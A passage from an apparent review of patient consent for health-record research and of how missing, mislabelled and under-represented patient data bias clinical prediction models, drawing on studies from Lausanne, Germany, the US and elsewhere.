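The Dutch participants were mostly over 60 and highly educated, and they had chosen to read the documents. Even so, nearly half did not know how wide a range of research they were being asked to allow.

Other patients do not know that research on records takes place. In a 2025 review, *Worldwide willingness to share health data*, Olsen, Dyda and colleagues found three studies that measured this. The share who did not know that researchers might use their data was 36% among mental health patients, 37% among cancer patients and 52% among people who had come to an emergency department.

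Patients' unprompted questions show the same gaps. In *General consent*, Allenbach, Kramer and colleagues examined how the university hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, had sought broad consent, known there as "general consent", since 2012. They analysed 4,737 entries in the hospital's log of patients' calls, emails and letters on the subject. In 350 entries, people asked why they had received the form, and in 320 they needed help to understand it or fill it in. Another 220 people asked whether they had to complete it at all, because they felt too old or too sick or had misunderstood what it covered. All these people had an unmet information need and contacted the hospital about it, but the log cannot show how many others had the same questions and threw the form away.

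A clearer leaflet could explain the safeguards for patient data, but it could not list every study covered by broad consent, because some have not been planned yet. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 members and 9 representatives of German patient organisations, most of which deal with chronic or rare diseases. Nearly all supported research on patient data, but most did not want to agree without knowing the purpose or likely outcome of the research. Several were also uneasy about how long the consent would last. One representative feared that AI might be able to identify patients from anonymised data within five years, a particular worry for people with rare diseases, who are easy to recognise.

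### Do these patients hold back?

The evidence that unanswered questions or distress lead to refusal is weaker. The German interviewees explained why they might hesitate. One representative described the problem of handing people a stack of papers to sign just after a bad diagnosis, and wanted patients to be able to take the form home and think it over. But the study recorded no refusals resulting from such hesitation. Its participants were also unusually well informed, and none had limited health literacy.

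Among 178,223 adults whom the hospital in Lausanne had told about general consent, emergency patients were less likely to reply and less likely to agree. Patients treated for an illness had 1.23 times the odds of replying that accident patients had, and 1.24 times the odds of agreeing if they did reply. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, nationality and how the hospital made the request. Allenbach and colleagues suggest that the shock of an emergency, stress and perhaps a temporary loss of capacity make it a bad time to decide, but they did not measure any of these. Another plausible reason is that accident patients may otherwise have little to do with hospitals, and so have little interest in medical research.

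How patients were asked had a far larger effect. Compared with staff whose only job was to collect consent, the odds of a reply were 4.4 times as high when doctors, nurses or administrative staff on the ward explained the form in person, and less than a tenth as high when the hospital wrote to patients after their visit. This is consistent with unanswered questions keeping people from replying, because a nurse can answer them on the spot. But a nurse at the bedside also reminds the patient, collects the form and is harder to ignore than a letter. The Lausanne data cannot separate these effects.

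A small study of dying patients gives more direct evidence that distress can stop people from taking part. Koulouris, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Best analgesia control in pancreatic adenocarcinoma study*, invited 56 people with inoperable pancreatic cancer at two English hospitals to fill in a monthly questionnaire. Forty-four declined. Nineteen of them gave severe emotional distress as the reason, 12 had no interest in research, and 4 had meant to join but then suffered complications of chemotherapy. However, filling in monthly questionnaires in the last months of life takes much more effort than giving permission to use existing records, so more of these patients might have agreed to the latter. It is also doubtful that more information would have changed their minds.

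Patients often postpone a decision for mundane reasons, such as the oversights found through telephone calls in Nijmegen, rather than because of doubt. Lausanne's experience with reminders is similar. Before May 2020 the hospital wrote to patients once, and 39% replied. After it added a second letter, 55% did. The share of repliers who agreed fell from 81% to 76%, but these figures imply that consent rose from about 32% to about 42% of everyone contacted. Roughly two-thirds of the additional replies were therefore consents, which suggests that most people who needed the second letter were not opposed to sharing their data. Other things may have changed between the two periods, including attitudes to research during the pandemic.

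A poor understanding of the consent form also doesn't usually stop people from agreeing. In the Dutch survey, 92.3% of those whose views Richter and colleagues could trace from start to finish were willing to give broad consent. The figure was 93.0% among German patients in the team's earlier research, although fewer than a third of the German comparison group understood that outside researchers could use the data. Perhaps ignorance leads patients to refuse only when they notice it and it bothers them. None of these surveys tested this, but it would fit the Taiwanese finding that better-educated people report more information needs.

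Patients who hesitate and never reply are left out of the data under opt-in rules but not under opt-out rules. Swiss law falls between the two, because researchers can in exceptional cases get permission to use the data of patients who never replied. This was one of the points that patients in Lausanne understood least. A patient there who leaves the form unanswered to keep her records out of research may therefore not succeed.

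### When answers put people off

Answering patients' questions sometimes puts them off, although the account so far assumes that it would lead them to agree. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, about software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. When patients read a brief description, 84 of them (81.6%) consented. When the text also explained the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, the number fell to 57 (55.3%).

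For about a quarter of these patients, consent depended on not having the details. Of the 103, 61 did not want the software's vendor to have their data. The result is limited evidence about research on records, because patients were deciding about a recording of their own visit and answered in a paid online survey in which more than 80% were graduates. Still, it means that a high consent rate is a poor measure of how well a hospital informs its patients. Better information could also leave a dataset smaller and, if some groups have more reason to object than others, more skewed.

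People ask more pointed questions when the data are for AI. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight online focus groups in which 41 British adults discussed three situations. Participants were most comfortable giving a limited set of data to a university for a cancer project. They were more ambivalent about a general research database when they were asked during a mental health consultation, and most cautious when a child's data would go abroad and to a company. Because the situations differed in several ways, the study cannot show how much a clear purpose matters by itself. But participants repeatedly said they wanted information about the specific study, time to reflect and no emotional pressure.

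Patients also want to know about the systems that doctors will use on them. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) held written online discussions with 42 American patients about tools such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs. The patients asked who had made the tools, how accurate they were, what limits they had and what data they were trained on. One wanted to know that "people like me have been represented" in the tests and trials.

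An honest answer to that last question would discourage a patient from an under-represented group. If such patients then withheld their data, the gap would widen. This is conjecture, since the discussions were about trusting AI tools, not sharing records, but under-representation might sustain itself in this way.

For *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues interviewed 36 participants in Berlin, often together with a partner or other support person, about a system that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days. Thirty-one had a limited understanding of how such systems work, which often led to scepticism and uncertainty. Thirty trusted their doctor more than the system on final treatment decisions, and none trusted the system more. Some also feared misuse of their health data. However, the patients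 had all agreed to join a study of this system, so their limited understanding had not kept them away, and the interviews could not include anyone who had stayed away for that reason.

### Why surveys find so much willingness

Most surveys find few reluctant patients, which suggests that doubts and unanswered questions are not a common reason for withholding data. In *Patients’ Willingness to Provide Their Clinical Data for Research Purposes*, Köngeter, Schickhardt and colleagues (2022) surveyed people on the cancer registry of a German state. Of the 838 who took part, 96.7% were willing to provide their data and only six refused outright.

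However, a third of all participants attached conditions, and those who were willing in general did not always accept a particular form of consent. When Köngeter and colleagues described broad consent, 58.6% found it acceptable, while 50.2% accepted use by default with a right to opt out and 38.5% accepted separate consent for every study. Most participants (63%) chose their GP's practice as the best place to decide, and only 21% chose hospital admission, when many hospitals make the request. In addition, 57.5% expected to benefit personally, although they had been told in the survey that they would not, so part of the high willingness rested on a misunderstanding.

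The registry had written to 4,155 people, and four in five did not complete the survey. The true figure could be anywhere from 19%, if none of them was willing, to 99%, if all of them were. The participants resembled the registry's patients in age, sex and type of cancer, which is partly reassuring, but people who answer a long questionnaire about research probably like research more than people of the same age and sex who ignore it.

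Surveys elsewhere show the same tendency on average but vary enormously. Olsen and colleagues combined 52 studies with 117,905 participants and estimated that, on average, 77% of people were willing to share their health data (95% confidence interval 71% to 82%). The prediction interval, the range in which the result of another such study would be expected to fall, was much wider, from 27% to 97%. Willingness depended heavily on who would get the data, with 80% willing to share with research organisations and 25% with companies that would use the data commercially. It was also higher among patients with cancer (91%) than in the general public (70%).

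The review reports that 13% of people were unwilling and describes the remaining 10% as uncertain. But the 77% who were willing comes from 52 studies and the 13% from only 33, so the remaining 10% doesn't measure uncertainty and may not correspond to any actual group of undecided people. Most of the studies were also weak on whether their samples represented the population and on how they handled non-response. Migrants, homeless people, linguistic minorities and victims of domestic violence did not appear in them as groups.

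Survey results can differ widely even within one country. In *Sharing health data for research purposes*, a telephone survey of 1,308 people in Germany, 91.2% would share their anonymised data with German universities. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, about 43% would share personal health data with public research institutions and 30% would not. The promise of anonymity and who receives the data may explain much of the difference. *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism*, another German telephone survey, advises caution about high approval rates because many people know little about data sharing and online surveys tend to be of lower quality. But the 91.2% came from telephone interviews, so the online format cannot be the only reason for high approval rates.

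Data from Lausanne allow a rare comparison between patients' survey answers and their actual responses to a consent request. For three months in 2022, the hospital sent a questionnaire with the consent form, and 18% of the 13,798 recipients returned a usable copy. Of these respondents, 70% said they had consented or would do so, but only 34% of everyone contacted in that period consented. Only 2% of respondents said they did not intend to reply to the consent request, whereas 54% of patients never replied.

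Two things could produce this gap. Some people may have announced a consent that they never sent, because ticking a box in a survey commits them to nothing. Or the people who filled in the questionnaire may have been far more favourable than the rest. If they all did as they said, the rate x among everyone else follows from

0.34 = 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.82 × x

which gives x ≈ 0.26. In that case the people whom the survey missed consented at well under half the rate of those whom it reached. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the hospital could not check them against the forms.

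To answer a survey of this kind, patients must do much the same things as they do for the consent form: open the envelope, read the language it is written in, feel well enough to concentrate and send something back. The Lausanne questionnaire was posted in French, with five other languages available on request, but patients requested only the English version. A patient who could not cope with the consent form was unlikely to complete six more pages about it. Willingness can therefore be high among respondents even if non-respondents had serious difficulties.

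### Asking the people who said no

A direct test would measure patients' information needs and uncertainty before they decide, record which of them release their data, and then compare models trained with and without the data of those who don't. None of the studies above did this. The Lausanne questionnaire came closest, because it asked people how well they understood the form and how they had answered it. Sixty percent gave themselves full marks for understanding on all 12 points. But so few refusers and non-repliers took part that Allenbach and colleagues could not compare their understanding with that of the patients who agreed.

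A much larger American survey shows which patients are more reluctant to take part in research. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* (Clayton, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reviews the work of eMERGE, a research network that combines genetic data with medical records. In a survey of 13,000 patients at the network's hospitals, about two-thirds were willing in principle to take part, whatever the type of consent. Black respondents, people with less education or lower incomes, and those who had less trust in researchers or more worries about privacy were more reluctant. Reluctance therefore differs between social groups, as it would have to in order to skew a dataset. But distrust and worry about privacy are not the same as unmet information needs, since a person may be well informed about researchers and still distrust them.

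The network's staff suspected that misunderstanding also led some people to decline. During the consent process, some worried about having genetic results in their medical record, at times apparently because they misunderstood what the record was. A survey of those who declined could have shown how common this was, but the ethics boards did not allow the researchers to ask them.

The Lausanne researchers decided not to approach patients who had refused, because they had just said no. They telephoned people who had never replied, and 32 agreed to an interview. These patients needed a better explanation of why they had received the form and what would happen if they ignored it. Most of those willing to talk favoured general consent.

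## Gaps in the records of patients who are included

Patients who never receive or sign a consent form may be absent from a dataset. Other patients are included, but their records lack visits, tests or personal details, or carry a misleading label. These are the losses at points 6 and 7 of the chain.

### Thin records

Many models take each diagnosis as a yes-or-no input. If no doctor has entered diabetes in the record, the input is "no", whether a blood test ruled it out last month or the patient has not seen a doctor for ten years. Researchers can see when a blood pressure reading is missing and fill in an estimate, but an undiagnosed disease looks the same in the data as no disease.

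People who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances of a diagnosis. Suppose that an illness has a probability p of coming to light at each visit, and that visits are independent of one another. After n visits, the probability that the record shows the illness is

P(recorded) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, this comes to 89% for a patient who makes ten visits and 36% for one who makes two. Two equally ill groups whose number of visits differed this much would look very different in the data.

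Incomplete records cause errors both when a model is trained and when it is used. During training, patients with undiagnosed illnesses count as healthy, so the model underestimates how often similar patients fall ill. When a doctor later uses the model on a patient with an incomplete record, the inputs omit some of the patient's existing illnesses, so the predicted risk is too low.

Models also pick up patterns in how doctors work. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process, such as whether a doctor had ordered a test, predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. An order can be predictive because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. But the absence of a test is reassuring only if a doctor saw the patient and decided against it. If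 the patient could not get an appointment, the missing test is not evidence about their health, and a model may treat the two cases alike.

In the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with an electronic record system, according to the same review. A hospital's dataset may therefore include their emergency care but little of their routine care.

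It is less clear how much these gaps damage predictions. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) presents a model that fills in missing laboratory results. The model's accuracy differed between racial groups, which the paper attributes partly to unequal access to care, since access affects which results are missing. This explanation is plausible, but race is only a rough indicator of access, and the difference could have other causes, such as the size of the groups.

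In contrast, *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), a general study of fairness in machine learning, found that the reason values were missing did not seem to affect accuracy or fairness. The method of handling gaps and the type of model mattered more, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, performed best. If this holds for health records, careful modelling can limit the harm from visibly missing values, but it cannot recover diagnoses that clinicians never made.

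A record can also be misleading because it lists a treatment that the patient did not follow. *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) varied the proportion of such records from zero to 90% in a training set fixed at 300 records. As the proportion rose, predictions became less accurate and the differences between Black and non-Black patients widened. Removing these records improved both, but if people skip treatment because they cannot afford it, this also removes poor patients from the training data.

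Researchers often cannot tell whether a group with few recorded illnesses is healthy or undiagnosed. In *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) reviewed 116 studies after excluding 45 others that showed differences between patient groups but gave no evidence of bias. They warn that some existing research still lacks evidence about causes.

### Tests that nobody ordered

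Researchers often label patients in a model's training data by their test results and count untested patients as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis work this way, as Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. Researchers include untested patients because a model trained only on tested ones might apply only to the small fraction of patients whom doctors test. But counting untested patients as healthy causes problems when doctors test some groups more than others. Chang and colleagues call this difference in testing rates disparate censorship, because an untested patient's true condition stays hidden.

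Suppose two groups have the same disease rate, 10%, and doctors test 80% of group A and 40% of group B. For simplicity, assume the test is always right and doctors choose whom to test regardless of who is ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients tested | 800 | 400 |
| Ill patients with a positive test | 80 | 40 |
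| Ill patients whom the data count as healthy | 20 | 60 |
| Disease rate in the data | 8% | 4% |

Under these assumptions,

recorded disease rate = true disease rate × share tested

A model given only each patient's group would predict a risk of 8% in group A and 4% in group B. A clinic that offered follow-up to everyone above 5% would invite all of group A and nobody from group B. Checking the model on held-back patients from the same hospital would not expose the mistake, because about 4% of those in group B would again have a positive test, matching the prediction.

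If the model had no information about a patient's group, and the groups were alike in every other way, it would predict 6% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. Chang and colleagues prove that in this situation the model performs equally well for each group, however much their testing rates differ. Different testing rates are therefore not enough on their own to make a model worse for one group. In practice, groups are rarely so alike, and a model with no field for race may still have inputs that are related to it.

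Doctors may also have good reason to test a low-risk group less. Chang and colleagues use a separate term, undertesting, for cases where patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients at the same risk in another. Undertesting can occur even when the groups' overall testing rates are equal, for instance if one group is sicker and should be tested more.

To find out when undertesting harms a model, the researchers simulated two equal-sized groups of patients, with ten characteristics per patient. They checked how often a model scored a sick patient higher than a healthy one, both within each group and between the groups. A gap in performance appeared in two circumstances.

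In one scenario, risk factors were more common in one group, and doctors undertested that group. The researchers made its testing threshold steadily stricter, while every sick patient in the lower-risk group got a test. The gap in accuracy between the groups grew as doctors missed more cases. When the researchers instead undertested the lower-risk group, accuracy within the two groups differed by at most 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. On this scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guesswork. Most sick patients belong to the higher-risk group, so undertesting that group puts more wrong labels into the data.

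A gap also appeared when the signs of disease differed between the groups. A heart attack, for example, may cause different symptoms in women than in men. If doctors decide whom to test by looking for signs typical of men, they will miss some women at high risk, and a model may learn that these women's symptoms are harmless. In the simulation, the gap widened as the signs of disease diverged and as testing became more unequal.

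These results concern only how well a model ranks patients. A model can rank a group's members correctly and still underestimate the risk of all of them, which matters when treatment depends on a fixed threshold, such as the 10% used for heart disease in the UK. The simulated patients were also simpler than real ones, because their characteristics determined exactly who was ill.

Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research dataset from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of the nine common tests studied, including the blood culture, which forms part of some definitions of sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove undertesting, and the two groups may have come to hospital with different problems. Perets and colleagues cite a similar difference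 outside hospital. At five US health centres, lesbian and gay patients had lower rates of cervical cancer screening than bisexual and heterosexual patients.

Equal testing would not remove every error of this kind, because a test can miss more cases in one group than in another. The missed patients then count as healthy, just as if nobody had tested them. Routine measurements can also be less accurate for some patients. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen, whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics and so between racial groups.

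If doctors use a model trained on such labels to decide whom to test, patients with wrongly low scores get fewer tests, and their illnesses can be missing from the next dataset too.

### Missing and mistaken group fields

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy between groups only if they know which patients belong to each group, and health records often omit this information or record it inaccurately. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) cites a New York City health system with 2.5 million patients, 57.9% of whom had no race or ethnicity on record. When patients there entered their own details, 66.5% chose different categories from those in their records. A third of the patients surveyed at one New York clinic and 22% at another identified themselves differently from the clinic's database.

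Some errors start at the front desk, where clerks may guess a patient's race from a surname or appearance. Staff often feel uncomfortable asking, and in one study 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling them. Hospitals also use different categories for race and ethnicity. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a project to pool the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients, in which some hospitals had over 100 subcategories of ethnicity. Some hospitals offered a single "multiracial" option, while others let patients tick several boxes.

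These errors affect some groups more than others. When researchers looked at patients who had been admitted to two different hospitals, white and Black patients usually had the same race on record at both, but patients in every other category often did not. The data are therefore least reliable for the groups that already have the fewest cases.

Mixing up groups makes the differences between them look smaller. Suppose that a model has a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 60% in group B. Among the ill patients recorded as A, a share a really belong to B, and among those recorded as B, a share b really belong to A. If these errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes,

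measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

With a = 5% and b = 30%, the measured sensitivities are 79% and 66%, so the measured gap is 13 points when the true gap is 20. Patients with a blank field are left out of the comparison.

In some countries, researchers cannot make the comparison from national data. Chen, Pierson and colleagues note that the national health databases of Canada and France do not record race or ethnicity. The same problem arises for language and disability when records lack a reliable field for them, as Nijmegen's did for language. English GP records, however, include Down syndrome diagnoses, so the QR4 team could check its score for these patients.

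### When cost stands in for need

The American algorithm that estimated patients' need for care used an accurate label, but the label measured spending instead of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year.

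The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital used the resulting scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra help from nurses and more appointments. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

If a score R is unbiased with respect to some outcome Y, Black and white patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average:

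E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same scores had roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were in worse health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

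The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had more illnesses on average but fewer outpatient visits, and they went to the emergency department more often. Lack of insurance cannot explain these differences, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some patients to get to a doctor, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduced the care they received.

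To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because Black patients made up only 11.9% of the whole sample, anyone who checked only the original numbers selected might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

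The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Because the patients were the same, the differences must come from the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case with a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. Some labels were still more biased than others, and its method could identify the least biased one.

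The choice of label involved a trade-off. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those ranked highest by the cost model. A hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would prefer the cost label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that conventional checks would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care patients use. They would not have shown that cost was a poor measure of need where access to care is unequal.

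Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

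Even the improved label counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. The gap in health between Black and white patients may therefore have been larger than the study found.

Need may not be the best thing to predict. Hospitals that use these scores assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra help. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* found that, among people on Medicaid (the US public insurance for people with low incomes), choosing patients by their likely benefit led to fewer acute care visits than choosing them by risk. The patients chosen for likely benefit more often had new diagnoses, denied insurance claims or social needs, while those chosen for risk tended to have several long-standing illnesses and a history of hospital use. Predicting benefit might therefore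 help some patients with thin records, but the study did not randomly assign patients, so other differences between the groups may partly explain its results.

Obermeyer has since been fairly optimistic. He told TIME in 2023 that such problems "are fixable" and that his team had worked with some of the companies to undo much of the bias. In testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) described the algorithm as one of a family of biased algorithms in both the public and private sectors. He discussed how far the industry had come since his study in a June 2026 podcast, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

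*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black people and has gaps for other groups. The main results of the 2019 study, for example, compare only Black and white patients. Poor records may be one reason for these gaps, since researchers cannot easily study bias against a group if hospitals often misclassify its members.

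## How a skewed sample produces a skewed model

Training a model means searching for the version that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Every record normally counts equally in that average, so a group with few records has little effect on the result. If group g supplies a share α_g of the records, and a model f makes an average error of E_g(f) in that group, training minimises

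E_data(f) = Σ α_g × E_g(f)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The error across the patients whom the system will serve has the same form, as Rolf, Worledge and colleagues set out in *Representation Matters* (2021):

E_patients(f) = Σ γ_g × E_g(f)

Here γ_g is the group's share of those patients. When α_g is smaller than γ_g, the group is under-represented, and training gives too little weight to errors on its members.

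### A hospital with two groups

Suppose a hospital asks all of its 1,000 patients for consent, and the gap in consent rates between two groups of patients is somewhat wider than the one between Dutch-born and Syrian-born patients in Nijmegen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Consent rate | 60% | 20% |
| Patients in the data | 480 | 40 |
| Share of all patients | 80% | 20% |
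| Share of the data | 92.3% | 7.7% |

A second version of a model might make one fewer mistake per 100 patients in group A than the first, but several more per 100 in group B. Group A is four times as large as group B among all the hospital's patients, so the second version is better overall only if it adds fewer than four mistakes per 100 in B. In the training data, A is twelve times as large, so training would select the second version even if it added eleven mistakes per 100 in B.

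The same weights distort the test. Suppose that the finished model has a sensitivity of 90% in A and 60% in B, that the disease is equally common in both groups, and that consent has nothing to do with disease within either group. The overall sensitivity is then

in the consented data: 0.923 × 90% + 0.077 × 60% = 87.7%

among all patients: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84.0%

The hospital would overstate the model's sensitivity by nearly four points. More importantly, it could not tell from either average that the model misses 40% of the sick patients in B.

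Reporting each group separately would reveal this, but not precisely. If the test includes 1,000 patients with the disease, only about 77 of them come from B. The 95% margin of error for B's sensitivity is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 77) ≈ 0.11

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%. For A, the margin is about two points. A test with 1,000 sick patients is also far beyond this hospital, which has only 40 consenting patients from B. If 20% of them had the disease, the test would rest on eight people.

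### Too few examples to learn from

Small numbers also make the model itself less reliable. Rolf and colleagues describe a group's error with a formula that separates the value of its own data from the value of everyone's:

E_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from group g, and n is the total number. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training the model on samples of different sizes. The first term shrinks only as the group's own records increase, while records from any group reduce the second. The last term does not depend on the amount of data.

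If the 520 records matched the hospital's patient mix, group B would have 104 of them instead of 40. If p is 0.5, this shortfall makes the first term 61% larger for group B, while the 64 extra records make it only 7% smaller for group A. Group B loses much more than group A gains because extra records help less when a group already has many.

The constants vary widely, however. In an experiment on distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions, the fitted value of p was 0.2 or less, which would make B's loss 21% or less. The overall error rose sharply when patients aged 55 and over made up less than a fifth of the training images. Images of younger patients seemed to do little to improve predictions for older ones, though the reverse was not true. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into such estimates, because quite different constants can fit the same results.

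A large dataset can still contain few examples of a particular type of patient. *Effective sample size* (2023) presents a measure of how many similar patients a prediction effectively rests on. This number fell below 30 for some patients in a dataset of more than 23,000 people. A patient with an unusual combination of age and illnesses can have few similar patients in the data without belonging to any group that a hospital records.

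### Noise, bias and variance

Much early work on fair prediction constrained the model so that its errors were similar across groups, often at some cost in accuracy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argued that developers should first find out why the errors differ. They split each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

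Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make. Bias, in this technical sense, is the extra error that arises when a typical trained model differs from that best prediction, for instance because it is too simple to fit both groups. Variance is the extra error that arises because a different training sample would have produced a different model. The gap between two groups is then

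gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

In the two-group hospital, the unequal weights can increase bias for group B, and the small number of records increases variance. More records from B would reduce the variance, and a more flexible model might reduce the bias. Reducing noise requires measuring something new about the patients. The gap in error between the groups can also look small because differences in bias, variance and noise cancel out.

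Chen and colleagues applied this approach to a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in a Boston hospital, based on the notes of 25,879 patients. The error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while white patients made up 70.8%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, but the model's error rates for them were very different, so neither group size nor the death rate can fully explain the results. Some of the gaps narrowed as the researchers added training data, which suggests that variance was part of the cause. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the researchers propose looking for missing inputs within such clusters.

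Their experiment on predicting incomes from US census data shows that the number of people from a group in the training data can matter, as well as the group's share of it. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the proportion of high earners the model missed fell by 40%, even though the mix of people stayed the same.

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) later pointed out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that under-representation can affect only the bias and variance in the formula, never the noise. One source of noise is breast tissue, which can obscure what lies behind it on a chest X-ray. This might explain why models trained entirely on women's X-rays still did worse for women than for men on some diseases. Adding more women to the dataset would not remove the obstruction, but a different kind of scan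 might.

Chen and colleagues excluded biased labels and the origins of the data from their analysis. Petersen and colleagues define error against the patient's true condition instead of the recorded one, so systematic mislabelling counts as a source of bias. This bias is hard to measure in practice because the true condition is often unknown.

Training itself can also favour the majority. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that during standard training a model can go through a stage of learning mostly the majority's traits, and that it needs a minimum amount of further training to learn the minority's. A developer who stops training early may therefore end up with a model that neglects a small group, even though that group's records contain the necessary information. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) finds that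 the size of the model and the penalty that keeps it simple also interact with group imbalance and wrong labels.

### When a group's share matters

Under-representation may do little harm if the same signs point to disease in both groups and the model is flexible enough to capture them. The model can then learn what it needs to know about group B from group A's records. In their research on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, Petersen and colleagues even found that increasing the share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved predictions for both women and men. They suggest that this can happen when the signs of disease are similar in both groups but clearer in one.

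Under-representation matters more when risk factors predict disease differently across groups. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* reports that the Framingham risk factors, a standard set of heart risks that includes smoking and blood pressure, have significantly different associations with heart disease in different ethnic groups. A model with one weight for each factor would fit mainly the largest group. A model with separate weights for each group could in principle do better, but it would have to estimate a small group's weights from very few people.

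In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much a group's share of the data matters. They adjusted already trained models on new data, varying one group's share from zero to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a model that looks for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the share of older patients made no difference to its accuracy on them. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data included none from that source.

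The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. Some groups that were rare in the original data, or for which the model was initially poor, gained almost nothing. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally. If patients with the same diagnosis look nearly the same to the model whichever group they belong to, changing the mix has little effect. The researchers proved a version of this:

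change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where ε is the largest difference between the groups' internal representations, measured among patients with the same diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 1.

Alloula and colleagues had already trained the initial models on a random sample that included every group, so even when the new data included no patients from a group, the model had been trained on some earlier. This would tend to make a group's share of the data look less important than it is. When they trained models from scratch, they found the same pattern with stronger effects. They also caution that comparing white with non-white patients can miss differences among the many groups in the non-white category.

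In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed a disadvantaged group entirely from the training data but kept it in the test data. They made eight comparisons in seven datasets, two of them medical. The gap in sensitivity between groups grew significantly in only two comparisons. For chest X-rays, the gap between men and women rose from 1 point to 6. For skin conditions, the gap between light and dark skin rose from 9 points to 11, which could be chance.

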